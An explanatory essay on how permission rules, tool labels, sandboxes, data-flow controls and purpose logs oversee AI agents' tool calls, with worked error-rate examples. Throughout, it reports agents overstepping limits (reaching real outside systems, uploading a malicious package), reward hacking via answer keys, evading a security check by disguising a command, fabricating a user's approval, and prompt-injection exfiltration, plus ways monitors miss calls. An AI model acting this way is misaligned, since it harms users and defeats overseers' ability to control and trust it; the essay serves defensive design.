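Four other incidents began with a false belief. Claude models had been told during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

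Those models had information that should have stopped them but did not act on it. An overseer watching for public internet addresses could have known something was wrong as soon as the first one appeared. Anthropic later searched its records for such addresses.

### Reads that send data out or bring instructions in

When an agent fetches a web page, it sends a server the page's address, which can also carry other information, such as a search term or a password. Whoever runs the server can receive all of it. "Read-only" is the wrong label for this request because the agent sends out information, even though the page stays the same. Anthropic's synthetic tests of data leaks include credentials hidden in addresses.

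An agent may also send a request to the wrong place by accident. In a few cases, Fable 5.1 gave the address of an internal resource the wrong ending, similar to typing ".com" for ".org". A stranger may own the guessed address. Anthropic counts this among several erratic but fairly harmless behaviours that together appeared in fewer than 0.001% of the responses it monitored.

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by writing a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a code-sharing site. Debugging is a search for the cause of a fault, so the purpose was at least partly to gather information. But the command would have put possibly confidential code on an outside service. An overseer could have known this from the command, which included the destination.

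Reading can also lead to harm through prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page that an agent is likely to read. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing instructions to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The agent opens the file while doing ordinary work for a user, then sends the settings.

In that sequence, the agent's purpose changed during a permitted read that altered nothing. An overseer who checks what tools return could have noticed the change at the read, but one who sees only the tool calls could not have noticed until the agent tried to send the data. Anthropic therefore scans tool outputs and adds a warning when something looks like an attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1. The safeguards in the table are these scans and, in the browser test, the auto mode classifier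 as well.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% |

The coding figures mostly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards passed many requests to it, and every successful attack in the two coding tests was against it. The testers had also trained both coding attackers on the 40 scenarios used in the test, and Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast. Still, an attacker may need only one success, and with safeguards on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts at each.

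Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, but the model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Reading the answer key

An agent that finds a test's expected answers or scoring code can pass without doing the work. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way its designer did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's setup.

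In a simple case, the agent reads the project's files to understand the task, comes across the scoring code, and writes something that earns a good score without solving the problem. The first reads are good practice, since programmers often open a test to find out what a function should do. The agent's purpose changes at some point between reading the scoring code and writing the solution. Unless the scoring code was plainly off limits, an overseer could not have detected this change before seeing the solution.

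Agents look for answers far more often than they are rewarded for finding them. On training tasks shared by recent Claude models, a classifier flagged attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model. On a large group of coding tasks, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, Mythos 5.1 made over 300 attempts for each success. Anthropic does not compare attempt rates between models that trained on different tasks, because whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context.

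Context matters even more when the task is to find an answer on the web. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified 11 problems in BrowseComp, a test of web research, that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8 of the 11, so they could evidently find most of the answers properly. An overseer who saw only the searches would need to know which pages contained leaked answers to tell whether the agents had solved a problem as intended.

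*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, compares three ways to detect it: tests the agent never sees, a language model judge, and a check for edits to test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added little to detection. The check for edits cannot catch an agent that only reads the expected answers and copies them into its solution, because that agent does not change the test files.

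### Harmless steps that look like tampering

A check for edited test files can also raise false alarms. Suppose an agent fixing a login bug suspects that the relevant test never runs. It changes the test's expected result to something absurd, runs the test to see whether it fails, and then restores the original. This is a sensible probe, but until the agent restores the file, an overseer sees the same edit that a cheating agent might make.

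In a harder case, found by Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1, a malfunctioning security check was blocking all of the agent's version-control commands. The agent rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognise it, and auto mode blocked the rewritten command. The command would have done no direct harm, but the agent was evading a control, even if a broken one. An overseer who considered only the command's effect would have missed the evasion. If the overseer considered only the disguise, they might have suspected a worse motive than getting on with the work.

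On another occasion, Fable 5.1 began an unrelated call with a command to delete `/dev/null`, a special file that discards whatever programs write to it. Many programs rely on this file, so the command looks like sabotage. Anthropic describes the command as erratic and its effect as fairly harmless.

In November 2026, several users claimed that Claude was silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. Breunig's explanation is that an agent that takes initiative nobody asked for can look like a saboteur. The users had some reason for suspicion. Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 would limit its help with AI development through safeguards invisible to the user, then dropped the plan after criticism. It also said that it had held back some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities during training. A user who finds an unexpected change in a project could therefore blame a hidden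 restriction, a weaker skill or excessive initiative, and the change may be consistent with all three.

### How often it happens, and why

Case reports do not show how often credential searches end well. An agent may hit an authentication error, look in the project's settings, find the token that the developer left there for it, and carry on, and nobody would report that as an incident. Auto mode makes an exception for standard ways of obtaining credentials. Estimating the risk would require sampling from all credential searches, including the successful and permitted ones.

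Reported cases are also an uneven sample of the harmful ones, because unauthorised reads are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company found its first three cybersecurity incidents by reviewing its records. OpenAI prompted the review by disclosing that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

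The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others that also had internet access. After finding a fourth incident among the missed transcripts, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is less than one incident per 100 million transcripts, but the first pass found no sign of internet access in most of the 481 million. The scan targeted serious break-ins, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents read files without permission.

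Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Fable 5.1 found the agent working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its boundaries, and its tests now include scenarios modelled on real incidents. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Fable 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries. Such tests can be used to compare models, but the rates depend on how often the testers put the agent in situations that invite such actions.

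The reports are even weaker evidence of what an agent was trying to do. Anthropic lists four reasons for dangerous actions: an agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow planted instructions or pursue a goal of its own. Any of these could produce the same search for tokens, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it was not seeing the fourth in practice.

Investigators with a full transcript can narrow the possible explanations. In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic identified biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. METR inferred that the models it tested seemed misaligned with users' goals, because they showed they knew what users wanted and disavowed cheating when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by an AI risk research institute, quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of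 reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

An agent's account can also be plainly false. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation and passed the check by quoting something the user had never written. The deletion was meant to free computing power for an experiment, so the agent probably used the false quotation to finish the user's work, but the user had not authorised the deletion.

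## Permission and monitoring rules and the errors they allow

People write permission rules before they know which calls an agent will make, so even a sensible rule can wrongly allow or block a particular call. We can test rules on the invented clean-up log. We assume that a careful reviewer would stop call 6, which searches the developer's settings for another credential, and call 9, which deletes twelve branches with the credential found there, but would allow calls 1 to 5, 8 and 10. A reviewer could reasonably allow or stop call 7, which moves a folder out of the project, so neither decision counts as an error.

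The table compares typical versions of five kinds of rule with this reviewer. Planning phases and sandboxes both make it easy for an agent to try things out, but they allow different errors.

| Rule | Harmless calls stopped | Harmful calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Label on each tool: reads run, everything else needs approval | 4, 5, 8 | 6 |
| List of commands: `ls`, `grep` and similar run, everything else needs approval | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 6 |
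| Data flow: private data may not go to outside services | None | 6, 9 |
| Read-only planning phase | 4, 8 | 6 |
| Sandbox with a copy of the project, no network and no credentials | 2, 5 | None |
| Log of purposes, reviewed afterwards | None | 6, 9 |

### Labels declared by the tool's author

The web has long used labels of this kind. Every request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, has a method such as GET or DELETE. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) marks GET and HEAD as safe and DELETE and COPY as unsafe, and cites the current standard, RFC 9110.

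An HTTP method is "safe" if "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change", according to the previous standard, RFC 7231, as quoted by the software consultancy thoughtbot. The server may still change something, but the client did not ask for that and is not accountable for it. Rose, on a web standards mailing list in 2017, presumed that the client makes this judgement alone because it can't know what the server is doing. The label therefore describes what the client is asking for, which is closer to purpose than to effect. It helps settle who is to blame for a change, but an overseer wants to know whether a change will happen.

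Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, tested how strictly websites keep GET and POST requests apart. Their software visited 10,000 popular sites without logging in, recorded requests sent with the unsafe method POST, and resent them as GET. On 407 sites (4.1% of the total, and 14.9% of those where the software could try the swap), at least one resent request got an equivalent response. An equivalent response does not prove that a GET request changed anything, since a search form may accept both methods. More worryingly, 7 of 115 requests that carried a security token went through as GET with an invalid token. The same sites rejected that token when it was sent by POST, so they evidently enforced the token check only for POST requests.

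Tools for AI agents have similar labels. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's author can attach four hints about whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. According to a post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool without hints counts as destructive and not read-only, and a server labeled read-only can still delete files. The reference page Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore says that applications should never base decisions on hints from untrusted servers.

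Many tool authors leave the hints out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools on remote servers. They found none on 26.0% of the tools, and only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2%. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled servers that users install locally and found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Tool authors labelled either all of a server's tools or none.

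Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared hints with source code in *When Neither Side Confirms*. Language models read the code of 366 tools and judged 269 of them destructive, meaning that a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The researchers then paired each destructive tool with each of 25 applications that run agents. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run by default without a person's approval.

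They calculated that if every application asked for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%, all of it destructive tools marked as safe. Across a wider set of 41 applications and developer kits, the share would be at least 10.6% after adjusting for destructive tools that their search program had missed. Some of these tools may do little damage, because human checkers found that the models had classified a few reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

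The policy would also ask users for approval much more often. Among pairs with a harmless tool that the search program had flagged, the share requiring approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. At present the hints have little effect, since a destructive hint made no difference in 39 of the 41 programs.

A tool's written description can be wrong too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code and found mismatches in 9.93% of 19,200 tools. The method was right 96.75% of the time on 400 real tools that people had also checked. About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects missing from the description. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as asking for approval before placing an order on a financial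 exchange, but placed it without asking.

Companies that label tools themselves avoid the problem of dishonest authors. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a trial feature that sorts tools into read, write and delete. By default, only write and delete tools need the user's approval. According to the same page, a tool with no configured rule is always allowed, so administrators would be wise to set rules explicitly. Docker's *Permissions* describes labelling calls as safe, destructive or unknown, so the software doesn't have to label an unclear call safe or destructive. In "balanced" mode the user decides about unknown calls, and in "restricted" mode, meant for unattended agents, the software refuses them.

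Even accurate labels fail on the clean-up log. If the agent has a separate tool for each operation, as the table assumes, calls 5 and 9 would carry the same label because both use the branch-deletion tool, once as a dry run and once for real. Calls 4 and 8 would both wait for approval, because call 4 writes a scratch file and call 8 executes code through the test runner. Call 6 would run because its label correctly marks searching files as a read. If the agent has only a general shell tool, as many coding agents do, one label would cover nearly the whole log.

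### Rules on the command and its target

A rule can instead match the contents of a call. Docker lets users write patterns such as `shell:cmd=ls*`, which matches any shell command starting with `ls`, and `write_file:path=/etc/*`, which matches writes to a system folder. Deny patterns take precedence over allow patterns.

One of Docker's sample configurations, for a "safe shell agent", allows commands that start with `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and a few similar words, and denies those that start with `rm`, `mv`, `sudo` and others. In Docker's strictest mode, the user decides about everything else. With these settings, the configuration would allow calls 3 and 10 in the log and refuse call 7. It would also allow call 6, a credential search, because the command starts with `grep`. The user would have to approve call 1, a harmless branch listing, because its command is on neither list.

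Rules that match the first word of a command also allow some commands that make changes. For example, a rule that allows `find` will allow `find . -delete`, which deletes files.

A more careful author could get all ten calls right by allowing `git branch`, `git fetch`, `npm test` and any push marked as a dry run, and denying commands that mention `~/.config`. But they would be writing the rules after seeing the log, much as Yang and colleagues wrote their scope statements from the benchmark's answers. A small change in a command's wording would defeat some of these rules. An agent that first moved into the home folder could search `.config` without typing the full path. A rule that looked for the word "delete" would miss `git push origin :old-login`, which deletes a branch without using that word.

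Rules on the target are more reliable when the program around the agent checks which file or server a call reaches, regardless of how the call is worded. They still depend on someone knowing in advance which targets matter. A ban on reading `~/.config` would also stop an agent that needed to check which text editor the developer uses.

### Rules on where data may go

A tool that searches a user's emails can be harmless in one session and dangerous in another, depending on which other tools the agent has, according to a Model Context Protocol post. The post borrows Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack with a calendar event. The attacker hides instructions in the event's description,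 the agent reads them, and a tool that runs code carries them out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule for a whole session. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' emails and a private calendar may run unsupervised only if it cannot send or change anything.

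Other systems follow individual pieces of data. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe one called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works roughly as follows:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text, such as an address from some meeting notes.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it.
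4. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against a policy.

An attacker who alters the meeting notes can therefore change an address but can't add a step to the program. The policy can then block a confidential document from being sent to an unauthorised address. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, chat, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, compared with 84% for an agent without CaMeL.

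*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. Once the agent has read untrusted text, FIDES blocks calls that a policy reserves for trusted sessions. To avoid this, the agent can leave the text unread in a variable and have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it, such as a yes-or-no question.

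Both systems aim to make reading safer by restricting what may follow it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses the same reasoning to exempt most reads from checks. The researchers sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 that read the user's own data, 24 that write or act externally, and one that fetches web pages. Calls to the 44 read tools skip the audit on the grounds that a read triggered by an attacker does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something. Calls to the web tool are audited because the address it requests can carry data out.

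That argument holds for theft if the later checks work, but it is weaker for an overeager agent, as the clean-up log shows. Call 6 reads a credential, which a data-flow rule would mark as private. Call 9, the deletion, sends that credential to the team's own server, where it belongs, so a rule against sending private data to outsiders would allow the call. To block the call, the rule would also have to record who is authorized to use each credential and for what.

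A stricter rule might stop call 9 for a different reason. It could treat branch names as untrusted input, because anyone who can push to the project can choose them, and require approval for any deletion based on them. The rule would still allow call 6, but it would stop every clean-up in which the developer had not listed the branches.

### Planning phases, sandboxes and dry runs

Some designs let an agent explore freely within a set area and protect everything outside it. The simplest is a read-only phase in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before it may change anything. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP server, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to Model Context Protocol.

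In such a phase, the agent could make the listings recorded in the clean-up log, but it could not save its list of candidate branches or run tests that write temporary files, though both would have improved the plan. It could still search the developer's settings for a credential. But if its plan mentioned deleting branches with a different credential, the developer would have a chance to read that.

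A sandbox is more useful for probes. In a copy of the project, the agent can move the old reports, run the tests and then discard the copy. It then matters much less whether call 7 is an experiment or a half-finished deletion, because the developer's own folder stays where it is. But the result can be misleading if the copy leaves out something that depends on the folder. For example, if a scheduled job on another machine reads the folder every month, the tests in the sandbox will pass and the agent will wrongly conclude that nobody needs the folder.

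If the sandbox also contains no credentials, call 6 finds none for call 9 to use. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of security, says it is a constant principle at the company that an agent's working environment should never hold a credential worth stealing. When an agent in Anthropic's Cowork product calls an outside service from a remote session, a separate program adds the credential to the outgoing request. Administrators can also remove single actions, such as deleting, from the services an agent can reach. For an email agent that reads web search results, Clinton recommends letting the agent write drafts but having a person send them.

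Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. In the log, call 2 updates the record of the server's branches and call 5 tests a deletion. Both need the server, so a sandbox without network access would block them.

Limits on one agent may also fail to limit what it can bring about through others. Anthropic used an agent to handle outages. It could read production logs, post in Slack and write new documents. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. The agent found the cause of an outage before any person arrived, then asked another agent, which could write code, for a fix. Classifying the first agent by its own tools would have missed this route to changing code. The safeguard that mattered was on the second agent, whose fix a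 person reviewed before it went live.

Dry runs and previews let an agent learn what an action would do without doing it. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with €1,500 for a trip that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip €100 over budget, and the flight is non-refundable. Price quotes or temporary holds that expire by themselves would have revealed the problem before the agent committed to the bookings. MCP's hints can't declare that a tool offers either. Some actions can't be previewed. For example, an agent negotiating for a user can't learn how the other side will react to an offer without making one.

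A dry run offers no protection if the model can end it. Yao and colleagues built a test server that refused to delete a note unless the call included `confirm=true`. They then planted an instruction in a list of notes to delete a second note that the user had not mentioned. In runs where the planted text did not mention the flag, agents attempted that deletion 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting the flag themselves. The server's refusal message included instructions for doing so. All five models were cheap, and one never attempted the deletion, so more capable models might do better. Even so, a person or a program outside the model has to decide when the dry run ends.

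### Logs that record what a call is for

None of these rules asks the agent what it is trying to find out. Liu and colleagues want logs to hold that information. For two of the disputed calls, an honest record of the kind they propose might look like this:

| | Call 6: search for a credential | Call 7: move the old reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pending decision | How to get past the server's refusal | Whether the folder can go |
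| Evidence before | The server refused the agent's credential | The reports are two years old |
| Expected change | Learn whether another credential exists | Learn whether the tests fail without the folder |
| Evidence after | Found a token | The tests pass |

This record would resolve most of the ambiguity in the bare commands. With it, an overseer could tell that call 7 is a probe and that call 6, which looks like an ordinary search, is an attempt to get around a refusal. The overseer could also distinguish calls 3 and 10, which are identical file listings, because only call 3's result is needed for a decision.

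An agent might explain call 6 by writing that it was checking which settings the project used. Anthropic withholds this kind of explanation from its auto mode checker because a false one might mislead the checker.

The two designs disagree less than they seem to, because they have different purposes. Liu and colleagues want an evaluator to be able to tell whether a call improved a later decision, and Anthropic wants to block harmful calls before they run. Software outside the agent could also fill in half of the record by saving the tool outputs from before and after a call. Only the pending decision and the expected change would then depend on what the agent reports.

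A reviewer can partly check those two entries against what the agent does next. Suppose the agent writes before call 7 that it will put the folder back if the tests fail. If the tests fail and it deletes the folder instead, the record is evidence against the agent. Without the record, the agent could make up a purpose afterwards to fit the deletion. The check doesn't catch a lie that fits all the later calls, and it comes too late to prevent an irreversible call.

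One way to combine the two designs is to let the agent's record count against a call but never in its favour. The checker that allows calls would not see the record, and a separate monitor would read it and could only raise an alarm. The monitor would then catch call 6 if the record was honest, and a persuasive record could not get call 9 approved. Anthropic similarly calls its checker and the monitoring of an agent's reasoning complementary. Rules about actions may catch a model that hides its reasoning, and monitoring the reasoning may reveal a problem when a model's actions look innocent.

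### What a wrong label costs

Many permission systems use labels to decide which calls a checker examines. Auto mode, for instance, skips its classifier for a fixed list of tools that cannot modify state. A label that wrongly exempts a call is a more serious error than a mistake by the checker, because nothing examines the call afterwards.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 are harmful, and every call goes to a checker that misses 17% of harmful calls and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. The checker blocks about 17 harmful calls (20 × 0.83) and about 40 harmless ones (9,980 × 0.004), so only about three in ten of its blocks are correct.

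Now suppose that half of the harmful calls skip the checker because their tools are labelled read-only. If s is the share that skips and m is the checker's miss rate, the overall miss rate is

s + (1 − s) × m

which gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.17) = 0.585, or 58.5%.

| Harmful calls that skip the checker | Checker's miss rate | Harmful calls caught, of 20 | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 16.6 | 17% |
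| A quarter | 17% | 12.5 | 37.8% |
| Half | 17% | 8.3 | 58.5% |
| Half | 0% | 10 | 50% |

If half the harmful calls skipped the checker, even a perfect one would miss that half, whereas the imperfect checker misses 17% when it examines every call. Developers who tested the imperfect checker only on the calls that reached it would still measure a 17% miss rate, so they would not notice the problem. They might even be pleased, because harmless reads would skip the checker too and false blocks would fall.

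The example is only illustrative. Both error rates are for auto mode but come from different test sets, and the 20 harmful calls and the share that skips are invented.

The audit by Yao and colleagues roughly indicates the size of one part of that share. If 5.4% of harmful calls skipped the checker because their tools were wrongly declared safe, the overall miss rate would be 21.5%. The 5.4% figure covers only tools that can delete, send, pay or run commands, and it counts pairs of tools and applications without accounting for how often agents call them. It also leaves out calls like the credential search, whose read-only label is accurate. Correcting false labels would not send those calls to the checker. They would be checked only if the exemption depended on what the agent is reading as well as on whether it changes anything.

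### Treating exploration as tampering

An overseer can also mistakenly stop an agent that is only trying to find something out. Anthropic argues that a single false block does little harm. The agent is given the reason and told to look for a safer way rather than work around the block, and it usually finds one. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops and asks the user to step in, or ends the session if no user is present.

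At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before it reached 20 blocks. If a stricter checker blocked 5% of harmless calls because they looked like tampering, the agent would reach 20 blocks after about 400. It could reach the limit of three blocks in a row much sooner, because an agent tracking down a fault may edit, run and restore the same file several times.

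A more serious problem is that the agent may go ahead with less information. In the earlier server example, deleting the directory gained 10 if it was unused and lost 100 if a service depended on it. Suppose the agent is 95% sure the directory is unused, and the user has already given permission to delete unused directories.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Read the access records, then decide | (0.95 × 10) − 1 | 8.5 |
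| Block access briefly, then decide | (0.95 × 10) − 1 − (0.05 × 15) | 7.75 |
| Delete now | (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) | 4.5 |
| Leave the directory | | 0 |

An agent that maximises this value would read the records if it could, and otherwise run the probe. If an overseer refuses the read as snooping and the probe as sabotage, the agent's best remaining option is to delete the directory at once, with a 5% chance of breaking a service. An agent that was only 80% sure that deletion was safe would leave the directory alone, so the same refusals would only waste its time. The overseer usually doesn't know which of the two agents it has.

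Requiring approval for the deletion as well would prevent the blind attempt, but the reviewer would have less evidence to go on. In the clean-up log, a rule that let the agent move the old reports but not run the tests would cause a similar problem. The folder would be left outside the project, and neither the agent nor the developer would know whether anything had needed it.
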